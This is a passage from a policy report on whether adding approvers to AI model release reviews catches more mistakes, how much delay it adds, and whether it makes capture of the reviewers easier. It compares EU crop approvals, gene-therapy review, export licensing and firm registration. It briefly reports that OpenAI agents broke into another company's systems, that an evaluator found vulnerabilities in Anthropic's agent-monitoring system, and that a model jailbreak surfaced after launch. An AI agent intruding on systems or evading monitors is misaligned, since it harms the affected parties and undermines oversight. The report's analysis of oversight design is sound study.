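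The application to grow the maize in Europe took much longer. In 2007 Pioneer sued the Commission for never having put a draft decision to a vote, according to the Commission's account in EUbusiness. *New GM corn gets controversial EU go-ahead* (2014) reports that in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had to deal with the application without further delay. The health commissioner, Tonio Borg, sent the application to ministers that November, and the following January the European Parliament urged them to reject it.

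On 11 February 2014, 19 of the 28 EU governments opposed the genetically modified maize 1507, five were in favour and four abstained, Common Dreams (2014) reported. The opponents still lacked the weighted votes to reject it, because Britain and Spain were in favour and Germany abstained. The Council announced that it was "now up to the Commission to authorise the maize 1507", as quoted in FoodNavigator's *Two-thirds of EU states reject approval of GM maize*.

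The Commission did not authorise it. Governments voted again in an appeal committee on 27 March 2017 and still produced no qualified majority. Greens/EFA, a European Parliament group that opposes such crops, noted that the vote could have led to the first new approval to grow one in Europe in 18 years.

On paper, the rules favoured Pioneer. EUobserver's *GMO maize vote highlights 'absurd' EU rules* explains that the Commission could approve the crop unless a qualified majority rejected it. But commissioners still had to sign the approval, which would have meant defying 19 governments. The Commission could in effect veto the crop by not signing. The court ruling produced only a vote, because the court could order a decision but not make it.

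The votes of 2005 concerned the same crop and deadlocked under the same voting rule, but the Commission resolved those deadlocks within months. The voting rule therefore explains why the governments couldn't agree, but not why the Commission was unwilling to settle the matter itself. The difference was probably political, since imported feed attracts less attention than a crop in a neighbour's field.

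In 2015 the EU tried to accommodate governments that opposed GM crops. Directive 2015/412 allows a government to ban a GM crop on its own territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy, even if the EU considers the crop safe. More than half of the member states used it that year. The 2017 vote still failed, even though a government no longer had to block a crop across the EU to keep it off its own land. Some governments presumably objected to the crop itself, or didn't want voters to see them helping to approve it.

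Before 2015, a national ban on a genetically modified crop had to be justified on safety grounds. Austria, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg and Poland each banned BASF's Amflora potato, which the EU had approved. According to the Commission's account in EUbusiness, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found every national safety ban submitted to it scientifically unfounded. This is evidence against the governments having spotted dangers that EFSA missed.

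Opponents of the maize also had an argument about consent. France's Europe minister, Thierry Repentin, called it incomprehensible to approve a crop that most member states did not want. According to Greens/EFA, Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president in 2017, repeatedly called the approval system "un-democratic". On this view, the delay prevented the Commission from overruling most of Europe's governments. But a clear rejection would have done that too and ended Pioneer's wait, so the delay looks like a stall by almost anyone's standards.

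Skipping steps to save time was also risky. In December 2013 an EU court annulled the approval of Amflora because the Commission had not followed the required procedure.

### Two federal reviews of one gene-therapy trial

In the 1980s and early 1990s, an American researcher who wanted to put new genes into patients needed approval from both the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs. NIH relied on its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists, ethicists and members of the public. CancerNetwork reported that the FDA would not consider a proposal until the committee had approved it. Each hospital or university also had an ethics board and a biosafety committee, so a trial at several sites could need many more approvals. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research*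 (2014) describes the whole system.

NIH's rules applied only to institutions it funded for this kind of research, but nearly all trials involved at least one such institution.

The delays added up before the first trial could begin. In 1988 the committee split over a proposal to put foreign genes into patients. According to *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a memoir by the trial's leader, the NIH director said on 18 October that a split vote on such a novel experiment was a problem and asked for unanimity. The researchers supplied more data, and on 9 December the committee approved the trial 13 to 0, with one abstention. Then Jeremy Rifkin, an activist, sued, arguing that the review had been inadequate. NIH took several months to settle, and the team treated its first patient on 22 May 1989.

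Asking for unanimity therefore caused a delay of about seven weeks, and a lawsuit from someone who was not an approver caused a longer one. The memoir presents the request for unanimity as strange, since its author could rarely get everyone to agree even in his own research group. The Institute of Medicine gives a different reason for the delay before approval: the investigators were reluctant to hand over safety data because they feared it would hurt their chances of publishing. Both accounts may be true. The extra weeks did give the committee more data.

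As applications multiplied in the early 1990s, the committee struggled to keep up. It met only four times a year, so a proposal submitted at a random time would wait more than six weeks on average for discussion. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) lists the remedies NIH tried. In 1993 it let members review single-patient trials in writing between meetings, and in 1994 it extended this to types of trial that members had routinely found low-risk. From 1995, a trial with no new delivery method and no new target disease needed only the FDA's approval.

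In Tsebelis's terms, the FDA had probably absorbed the committee on routine trials, so the second approval added only time.

In July 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee and leaving all approvals to the FDA. NIH received 71 written comments, of which 23 supported ending the committee's power to approve trials and 24 opposed it. Commenters from industry supported the change by 11 to 0, while consumer groups opposed it by 4 to 0 and private citizens by 7 to 2. Opponents pointed out that the FDA does not routinely consider moral questions, and that it could ignore the committee's advice once the committee could no longer refuse approval.

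Varmus kept the committee as a place for public discussion but ended its approvals. His main reason was that the FDA had legal authority over trials and NIH was duplicating its work. He also argued that people often mistook NIH's safety approval for a scientific endorsement, even though some trials were badly designed. An extra approver can therefore give false reassurance, a harm that counts of delays don't measure.

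Jesse Gelsinger, a patient in a gene-therapy trial, died in 1999, soon after the committee had lost its veto. The investigations that followed found that serious side effects had been poorly reported, that the researchers had conflicts of interest, and that the FDA had not shared enough information with NIH. A second veto would have done little good if the second reviewer also lacked the information. NIH and the FDA responded by coordinating their reports of side effects and making more of them public.

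The committee's role kept shrinking. Under rules described in NIH (2016), it would discuss a trial only if a local board asked for its help and the trial was unusual, for example because it used a delivery method never tried in humans, or if NIH's director selected the trial because it raised serious scientific or ethical concerns. NIH had to answer a board's request within ten working days. If NIH agreed, the local biosafety committee could not approve the trial until the national committee had finished, so the national committee could delay a trial even though it had no veto. According to Finch and Gostin (2026), in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, about 1% of trials in this period needed the committee's review.

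NIH stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials altogether in 2019. NIH (2019) argues that the evidence no longer justified giving gene therapy a layer of oversight that other clinical research did not have. A successor panel discussed new biotechnologies in general until the government closed it in 2025.

The review's defenders valued it mostly because it was public. Only the committee examined trials in open meetings and published the transcripts. Some people who wrote to NIH in 2018 said that local boards lacked the expertise to judge these trials and had learned from the committee's discussions. NIH replied that the boards could bring in outside experts. Finch and Gostin add that the FDA has no power to consider questions of values, and that an advisory forum is unlikely to cause delays. Gostin had chaired the Institute of Medicine panel that recommended limiting the committee to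 exceptional cases, so he was not arguing for a return to the old veto.

James Wilson, a gene-therapy researcher who attended the committee's meetings from the late 1980s, wrote in *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done* that its oversight had been essential to the field's development but that it was time for it to end. His view seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. A second review was worth more when trials were few and nobody understood the risks. By the mid-1990s, much of it repeated the FDA's work, and the useful part, open discussion, didn't require the power to refuse approval.

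### A ladder for disputes over exports

American export licensing is designed to handle disagreements among agencies. President Clinton set out the procedure in Executive Order 12981, printed in the Federal Register's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The Commerce Department receives each application, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency may review it. If any of them objects, the application moves up through higher levels of review.

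| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | Commerce | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | The reviewing agencies | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, appointed by Commerce, decides alone | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 | 74 |
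| Export Administration Review Board | Heads of the agencies, by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the president | The head of an agency that disagrees | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to exactly 90 days, which is the order's overall limit for settling an application or referring it to the president.

No single reviewing agency can block a licence under these rules. It can only appeal to more senior people, and each step takes more effort. The first appeal needs the signature of a Senate-confirmed official, and the next needs a letter from the head of the agency. If nobody appeals in time, the latest decision is final. An agency can take its objection as far as the president, but it will probably let the matter drop if it cares only a little.

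An agency "shall be deemed to have no objection" if it does not send a recommendation within 30 days, or if it recommends refusal without giving reasons and citing the law and regulation behind them. A reviewer therefore can't stall an application by ignoring it or by saying no without explanation.

Applications can still take longer than the limit, though. The clock stops while officials wait for information from the applicant, check a foreign buyer, seek another government's assurances about how the buyer will use the goods, or consult allies. An agency can stop it repeatedly by asking for more information. The president has no deadline at all. The order also gives applicants no right to sue over a breach, so an exporter whose application overran could not use the order as Pioneer used EU law.

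The voting has changed a little since 1995. The disarmament agency has become part of the State Department, which leaves four departments, and the original text has no rule for a two-to-two tie. A 2018 statute, available from govinfo, allows the Operating Committee to decide cases about "emerging or foundational technology" by majority vote, so Commerce's chair may no longer make the first decision alone on some new technologies.

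An application for the licence Anthropic needed in June 2026 would normally have gone through this process. Ninety days is short compared with the wait for maize 1507, but five times as long as Fable 5 was offline.

The order shows how the process should work, and actual licensing times may be quite different. Exporters have long criticised parts of the American system (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The order itself gives reasons for taking time, which officials use to find out whether a buyer is genuine and reliable and to weigh the risk that the goods will contribute to the spread of weapons. It allows extra time for the buyer checks and foreign assurances, which seems sensible because a fixed deadline would force officials to decide without them.

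### Starting a firm in 85 countries

The first three cases are single systems, so it is hard to generalise from them. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) counted every procedure that a standard small firm had to complete in 1999 before it could legally open in each of 85 countries. A procedure was any required dealing with an outside party, such as a registry, tax office, notary or bank.

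The number of required procedures ranged from two in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic, and averaged about ten. The official minimum time ranged from two business days in Australia and Canada to 152 in Madagascar, and averaged 47. These times assume that nobody caused delays and that the entrepreneur handled procedures in parallel wherever possible, so real waits were probably longer.

More procedures generally meant more time, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But Spain and Japan each had 11 procedures, which took at least 82 business days in Spain and 26 in Japan. In Georgia the 13 official procedures took 69 business days and cost $375 in fees, yet an entrepreneur could pay an advisory firm $610 to finish them in three days. Much of the official waiting time there can't have been needed for checking anything.

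The researchers then tested whether the procedures kept out bad firms by checking whether countries with more of them had better products and fewer accidents. Those countries had fewer firms certified to international quality standards, even after allowing for national income. They did not have less water pollution or fewer deaths from accidental poisoning.

Countries with more procedures also had more corruption. Among countries with the same income, those with twice as many procedures scored about 1.3 points worse on corruption, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers compare the effect of ten fewer procedures on corruption to the difference between Italy and France. They favour the explanation that officials create procedures to collect bribes.

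Other explanations are possible. A country with dishonest traders and weak courts might need more screening and still end up with worse products, or it might have to accept some corruption to have any screening at all. Djankov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out these explanations. But when they compared countries with similarly free newspapers and similarly effective courts, extra procedures still weren't associated with better results. The link with corruption was also stronger in richer countries, which doesn't fit well with the idea that good rules go wrong only where governments are weak.

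A more basic problem for AI oversight is that most of these procedures were not safety reviews. The average country had 0.34 health and safety procedures and 0.14 environmental ones, together less than 5% of the total, because the researchers had chosen an ordinary firm with no industry-specific requirements. France, for example, required proof of the founder's marital status. The failure of such paperwork to improve products is weak evidence about whether a competent laboratory would catch a dangerous AI model. Many procedures also weren't vetoes. In Bulgaria, collecting a registration certificate and paying the fee for it at a bank counted as two procedures.

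The study is better evidence about what happens when steps accumulate. Each may seem reasonable alone, and nobody is responsible for the total.

### What a comparison can support

| Case | Who had to agree | Distance between them | Deadline | If they did not agree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing maize 1507 | A weighted majority of governments, or failing that the Commission | Wide | None that forced an approval or refusal | The Commission could approve, but did not | Undecided after 16 years |
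| Early gene-therapy trials | NIH, the FDA and local boards | Narrow on safety, wider on ethics | None at NIH; quarterly meetings | The trial waited | First trial: seven months from the call for unanimity to treatment |
| Export licences | Commerce; others could appeal | Varies from case to case | 90 days, with exceptions | The last decision stood unless someone appealed | Limit only |
| Starting a firm | The offices behind 2 to 21 procedures | Unknown | Varied by country | The firm could not open legally | 47 business days on average, at best |

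The entries for distance are rough judgements.

As in legislatures, the number of approvers is a poor predictor of delay. Gene-therapy researchers needed at least four approvals, yet they started their first trial within months of a split vote. After February 2014, maize 1507 needed only the Commission's approval, which never came because the Commission had no reason to act that outweighed the trouble of acting.

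We cannot conclude that deadlines and a default of consent would have kept Maize 1507 from stalling, because nobody assigned these rules at random. American agencies may have accepted strict deadlines because they mostly agreed, or because one president could order them to. When a technology frightens voters, governments may respond by adding reviewers and avoiding deadlines, in which case the controversy causes both the cumbersome process and the delay. Maize 1507 is also famous because it stalled, while crops that were approved without a dispute attract less attention.

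Comparisons within a case are safer. The maize votes of 2005 and 2014 show that the same voting rule can lead to approval within months or to no decision for years. Gene therapy shows that a field can lose an approver and still keep the public discussion that the approver's defenders valued most, at least for two decades. But gene therapy also became less novel over that time, so its history doesn't prove that the second approval was unnecessary in 1988.

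Whether the approvers share a superior who can settle their disputes may matter more than anything in the table. The president could settle a dispute over an export licence, and NIH and the FDA belonged to the same government department, so someone above them could end their overlap. The EU's governments and the Commission had no superior who could approve the maize for them. In AI oversight, the president can decide between the Commerce Department and the NSA if they disagree about a model, but nobody can do the same for the Commerce Department and the European Commission.

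## Do extra approvers catch more mistakes, and at what cost in delay?

The cases so far show how much delay extra approvals add, but not how many mistakes they prevent. Reviewers can release a model they should have held or block one they should have released. In the simplest model of review, each added veto makes wrong releases rarer and wrong blocks more common. This assumes that reviewers judge independently, take as much care as they would alone, and vote according to their own findings, but real reviewers may do none of these things.

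### When all must agree and when one is enough

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organising people who make errors of judgement. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau accept it. In a "polyarchy", two firms screen projects separately, and a project goes ahead if either accepts it. The economists had bureaucratic and market economies in mind, but their hierarchy is also the unanimity rule for AI releases, and their polyarchy is the any-one rule.

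If each screener accepts a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*), so it accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The better arrangement depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do. If the screeners never made mistakes, both arrangements would accept the same projects.

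Suppose, for illustration, that two reviewers examine 100 models, ten of which are dangerous, and that each reviewer independently passes a dangerous model 20% of the time and rejects a safe one 10% of the time. Switching from unanimity to the any-one rule would release about 16 more safe models and three more dangerous ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release did less than about five times as much harm as a safe release did good. A model that helped someone make a weapon could easily do more harm than that.

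| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, all must agree | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Five reviewers, all must agree | 0.03% | 41.0% |
| Three reviewers, any one suffices | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Three reviewers, two must agree | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Five reviewers, four must agree | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Under unanimity, a dangerous model gets through only if all three reviewers wrongly pass it, but a safe model needs three correct judgements.

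The two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both types than a single reviewer, because one person's mistake no longer decides the outcome. For every 100 models submitted, it would release about one more dangerous model than a rule requiring all three reviewers to agree, and block about 22 fewer safe ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz treat the number of members and the level of consensus as separate choices, and weigh both against the cost of more evaluation.

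In the last row of the table, five reviewers who can overrule one dissenter are slightly better at blocking dangerous models than three who must all approve, and they block less than a third as many safe ones. So a process can benefit from more reviewers without giving each of them a veto.

### Reviewers who share the same evidence

The very low rates of wrong release depend on reviewers judging independently. Suppose that half the time all the reviewers share one judgement, perhaps because they rely on the same test, and the rest of the time they judge independently. If all three reviewers must approve a release, 10.4% of dangerous models are then released, which is the average of 20% when the reviewers share a judgement and 0.8% when they don't.

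Adding reviewers can't bring the rate of wrong releases below 10%, because whenever reviewers share a judgement they are no better than one reviewer. It also keeps raising the rate of wrong blocks. Going from three reviewers to five lowers wrong releases only from 10.4% to 10.02% but raises wrong blocks from 18.6% to 25.5%.

The figure of one-half is an assumption, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't provide a measured rate to replace it. That evidence does show that outside evaluators often work under the same limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which describes practice as of December 2025, reports that most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. They depended on developers' goodwill for further access and sometimes for funding.

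*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, most outside evaluations still consisted of sending questions to a version of the model that the developer supplied. If that version differs from the one customers eventually get, every evaluator may miss the same problem.

Short reviews probably make the overlap worse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they rely on existing tools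 and public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

Reviewers who share a benchmark also share its gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) points out that if developers leave a harm out of a benchmark, nobody who tests within that benchmark will find it. Gaikwad found harmful behaviour in a current open-weight model when people wrote to it in languages other than English. English benchmarks miss this behaviour, so three reviewers using the same one would all miss it.

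Official standards could spread such gaps. The US testing body CAISI has drafted guidelines for automated benchmark tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns that if the tests measure only accuracy and reach the model through a developer interface, they won't show whether the safeguards hold in the product people use.

Using different benchmarks is only a partial answer, since reviewers might then disagree because of their tests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a study in which the same model refused between 13% and 58% of requests, depending on which benchmark for excessive refusals the researchers chose. If approval must be unanimous, random disagreement of this kind causes more deployments to be wrongly blocked.

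Extra reviewers are more useful when they can see something the others can't. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems, but they could not query the model involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that both visits were short and narrow, so they show what reviewers can find with this kind of access, but not how reliably they find it.

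*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that British and American government testers have also found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. But several groups tested Fable 5 before its launch and the jailbreak still came to light afterwards, so having several testers doesn't guarantee that they will catch every problem.

### Reviewers who relax because others will check

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. One reason is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. A flawed benchmark could do this if several approvers relied on it. Another is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people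 take bigger risks because the extra protection makes them seem acceptable. An AI developer might similarly submit a model earlier, with less testing, if five other bodies were going to examine it.

Sagan's argument shows that extra guards can backfire, but it doesn't show that they usually do. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but measuring how much people relax takes experiments.

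*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments, each with about 60 participants. Volunteers searched 320 images for a rare target, the letter E, in a task modelled on reading mammograms. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with one person checking after the other.

In the first experiment, the second checker could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two people searching independently would have found about 64% between them, so knowing that somebody else was also looking did not make the checkers relax. The pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 against 1.6 for people working alone.

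In the second experiment, the second checkers saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable colleague. They spent 7.0 seconds per image, while the first checkers spent 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6, so part of the gap may have come from first checkers working harder because a colleague would see their results. In the final block of images, the supposed colleague missed every target. The first and second checkers' own finds still added up to 6.1 of the nine targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone.

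Other studies that Cymek describes are less encouraging. When two people monitored an aircraft's autopilot at the same time, they caught no more failures than one person did. In a document-checking task, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been very reliable.

Extra AI reviewers stop helping if each reviewer relaxes too much. In the illustrative case, three independent reviewers do no better than one careful reviewer if each passes dangerous models 58% of the time instead of 20%. If they share a judgement half the time, that break-even rate falls to 36%. Reviewers who rely on the same evidence therefore have much less room to relax.

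Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a toy model in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* to show how adding actors to a chain could dilute responsibility. They assume that the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(*n*−1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of actors and α is the chance that one actor coordinates with the others. They set α at 0.95, which gives 30% for three actors and 13% for six. They also assume that a binding veto restores the share to 100%, so the model can't be used as evidence that vetoes work.

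### Approving because your vote matters only if the others agree

A conscientious reviewer may also approve a model despite a worrying test result. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies this problem in juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only when everyone else votes to convict. A strategic juror therefore assumes that the others have voted that way, treats this as evidence of guilt, and may vote to convict despite personal doubts. The paper shows that unanimity can then make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that the risk of convicting an innocent person may increase with jury size.

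The same reasoning applies when every reviewer must approve an AI release. This example keeps the illustrative error rates and assumes that one model in ten is dangerous. If reviewers consider releasing a dangerous model nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, they should approve a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 10%.

A reviewer who got a bad test result and considered only that result would put the chance of danger at 47% and refuse. But with two other reviewers, the refusal changes the outcome only if both of them approve. If they approve only when their own tests go well, the chance of danger given one bad result and two good ones is 4.2%, so the first reviewer should approve.

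If everyone reasoned like this, approvals would depend little on the test results, and it would no longer be safe to trust those approvals. In the stable outcome, a reviewer with a bad result still approves about 15% of the time with three reviewers and 45% with five.

| Reviewers, all must agree | Wrong releases, honest votes | Wrong releases, strategic votes | Wrong blocks, strategic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
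| 2 | 4% | 4% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.4% | 23.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.6% | 24.5% |

When reviewers vote strategically, going from three to five increases the rate of wrong releases, but this depends heavily on how much worse they consider a wrong release than a wrong block. If they considered it ninety times as bad, a panel of three would vote honestly, and a panel of five would release only 0.27% of dangerous models. So the problem is smaller where reviewers are most afraid of a catastrophe.

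In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors don't discuss the case before voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either communication among jurors or the possibility of a mistrial. With either change, it identifies general conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. AI reviewers can usually talk to each other, and a developer can resubmit a model that reviewers have held, much as prosecutors can retry a case after a mistrial. Strategic approval is therefore probably a smaller danger for AI releases than the table suggests.

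Discussion has its own drawback, though, since Cymek's second checkers spent less time on the images when they could see a colleague's marks. A sensible compromise would be for reviewers to each record test results and a provisional decision before seeing anyone else's, then compare notes before the final vote.

### How long several reviews take

Now suppose that each review takes 30 days on average, with exponentially distributed times. Many reviews then finish quickly and a few drag on, and a review that has already lasted a month will need another month on average. Thirty calendar days is close to the EU code's 20 business days.

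| Reviews | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 90 days | 55 days |
| 5 | 150 days | about 68 days |

When three reviews start together, the first finishes after 10 days on average, the second 15 days later, and the third 30 days after that. The developer has to wait for all three, which takes 55 days on average. If every review took exactly 30 days, all three would finish in 30 days, so most of the benefit of a deadline would come from cutting off the long reviews.

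The figures for sequential reviews assume that every reviewer approves. If a refusal ends the process, a decision takes about 37 days on average for a dangerous model, because the first reviewer usually stops it, and about 81 days for a safe one. The longest delays therefore fall mostly on safe models.

A two-of-three vote is much quicker. When three reviews run at the same time, the first two finish within 25 days on average, and the third matters only if those two disagree. A decision on a safe model would take about 30 days, the same as with a single reviewer.

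If several reviews run at the same time and the developer retrains the model to fix a problem one reviewer found, the others may have tested a version that nobody will release. Running reviews in sequence avoids some of that waste, but a late fix can still mean repeating the earlier reviews.

These waits are long compared with the time between model releases. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September, or one every 19 days. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. With three simultaneous reviews, each Anthropic model would reach customers about eight weeks late, and about two newer models would be waiting by the time reviewers approved it. Anthropic could still release models as often as before, because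 the reviews of different models can overlap.

Customers also switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of about six weeks for AI models in use, based on data from the cloud company Vercel. A developer would therefore lose much of its market during a 55-day wait if its rivals did not have to wait too. If all developers faced the same reviews, none would fall behind the others, and the delay would mainly hurt users, who would get every improvement later.

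Overlapping reviews also need staff. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 23 flagship releases from seven laboratories in the first half of 2026, about one every eight days. An office that reviewed each for 30 days would have nearly four reviews under way at any time. If it could handle only three at once, the backlog would keep growing, and the average wait would soon far exceed 30 days. The count comes from a newsletter and depends on what qualifies as a flagship, but even half that rate would keep two review teams busy.

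Reviewing fewer models would help. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, lists four models that set new records on its index between September 2024 and April 2025, an average of 72 days apart. At that pace, three reviews run at the same time would usually finish before the next record. But releases have sped up since then, and a model doesn't need to set a record to be dangerous.

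Developers and governments could also shorten the reviews. If reviews averaged seven days each, the slowest of three simultaneous reviews would finish in about 13 days, the length of GPT-5.6's restricted preview. But outside evaluators had roughly a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and evaluators with so little time tend to rely on the same public benchmarks. Shorter reviews would therefore lose some of the independence that makes extra reviewers useful.

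## Do extra approvers make capture harder or easier?

So far, this report has assumed that nobody bribes or pressures the approvers, although they may be mistaken, careless or strategic. An interested party may want to obtain a release that honest approvers would refuse, or to block one that they would allow. When all approvers must agree, each extra approver makes it harder to obtain the release and easier to block it.

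### The odds of capture for release and for a block

Suppose an interested party has an independent 5% chance of capturing each approver. If approval must be unanimous, the party must capture every approver who would otherwise refuse, possibly all of them, to get an unjustified release, but only one to get an unjustified block.

| Approvers, all must agree | Enough captured to release | Enough captured to block | Release, if half the risk is shared | Block, if half the risk is shared |
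|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 2.5% | 14.4% |

The very low figures for release assume that approvers decide independently. If one political superior can instruct them all, an interested party only has to win over that superior. If it has a 5% chance of doing so, it has a 5% chance of securing or blocking release, however many approvers there are. A single lobby that offers every approver the same jobs or arguments has a similar effect.

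The last two columns show a middle case, in which half of each approver's 5% risk comes from a superior or lobby that sways them all. With three approvers, the chance of an unjustified release is 200 times as high as under full independence. Adding two more approvers barely reduces that chance but further raises the risk of an unjustified block.

Interest groups may push harder in one direction than the other. But even if each approver had a 20% chance of being captured by groups that want a release and only a 1% chance of being captured by groups that want to block it, with three independent approvers there would be a 0.8% chance that all three were captured for release and about a 3% chance that at least one was captured to block it.

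Under a two-of-three rule, capturing two approvers is enough either to force a release or to block one. If each approver independently has a 5% chance of being captured, the chance of capturing enough of them is 0.7% in either case. If four of five must agree, the chance is 0.003% for forcing a release, which takes four captured approvers, and 2.3% for blocking one, which takes two.

The odds reverse when blocking a model, rather than releasing it, requires everyone's consent. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require both the Commerce Department and a federal judge to agree before the government could block a model. If the chance of capturing each were an independent 5%, a party that wanted to keep a dangerous model on sale would have a 9.75% chance of capturing at least one, which would be enough to prevent a block. A party that wanted an unjustified block would have to capture both,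 and would have a 0.25% chance of doing so.

### Dividing what each regulator can sell

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) makes the best-known argument for using several regulators. It starts from the fact that a regulator learns things about a company that the government doesn't know. A corrupt regulator can keep quiet in return for a share of the company's gain. The government can reward honest reports, but the reward must be worth at least as much as the company's bribe.

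Suppose a model has one dangerous ability in biology and another in hacking. If one office tests for both, the developer can pay it to hide both. If two offices each test for one, neither can promise that the model will be released, because the other may report what it found. The developer therefore won't pay either office much to stay silent, so the government can spend less to keep both honest.

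Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, explains that each regulator ignores how its own honesty affects the other's chances of striking a corrupt deal, and that the government takes advantage of this lack of coordination. Laffont also describes a related argument by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole for dividing the investigation itself. If a single investigator is rewarded only when a decision is made, and has already found evidence for one side, looking for evidence for the other could only jeopardize the reward. Two investigators, each assigned one side, both have a reason to keep looking. For AI, one team could look for evidence that a model is safe and another for evidence that it isn't.

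Laffont says a major weakness of all these arguments is that they assume the regulators won't collude with each other. If they colluded perfectly, they would behave like one regulator and the benefit of separating them would disappear. He argues that a government can make collusion harder by limiting what each regulator knows about the other, but he accepts that the possibility of collusion makes separation less valuable. He also warns against letting regulators supervise each other, because they can then trade favours.

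Another objection is that dividing the work may leave each office with too few experts. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of Moss and Carpenter's book on capture, draws this objection from Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries such as finance. McCarty describes regulators who are honest but don't understand the industry well enough to regulate it without its help. Splitting them up could make each more dependent on industry insiders. Laffont similarly advised developing countries short of trained staff to start with centralised regulation and divide it later. People who can test frontier models are also scarce, so a developer might find it easier to influence two weak offices than one strong one.

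### Every gate can charge a toll

Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue in *Corruption* that corruption is very high under weak governments that don't control their agencies. Part of the reason is that an official who charges for permission ignores the damage the price does to everyone else's business, including that of other corrupt officials.

Suppose 100 projects would go ahead if permission were free, and the share that still goes ahead is 1 minus the total toll. Each of *n* gatekeepers sets a toll *p* to maximise its own revenue, taking the others' tolls as given. Each gatekeeper's best toll equals the share of projects that still go ahead, so *p* = 1 − *np*. This gives *p* = 1/(*n* + 1) and a total toll of *n*/(*n* + 1).

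| Gatekeepers | Total toll | Projects that go ahead | Gatekeepers' combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 17 | 14 |

One gatekeeper cuts activity to half of what it would otherwise be, and three cut it to a quarter. The three also collect less in total than one would, so both they and the applicants would be better off if one authority set the price.

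This argument and Laffont and Martimort's mostly concern different abuses, though they seem to contradict each other because Laffont and Martimort see coordination between regulators as the danger. Separating regulators makes it harder for a company to get a release it shouldn't by paying one of them to hide a fault. But every extra gatekeeper can threaten to block a project that should go ahead unless they are paid.

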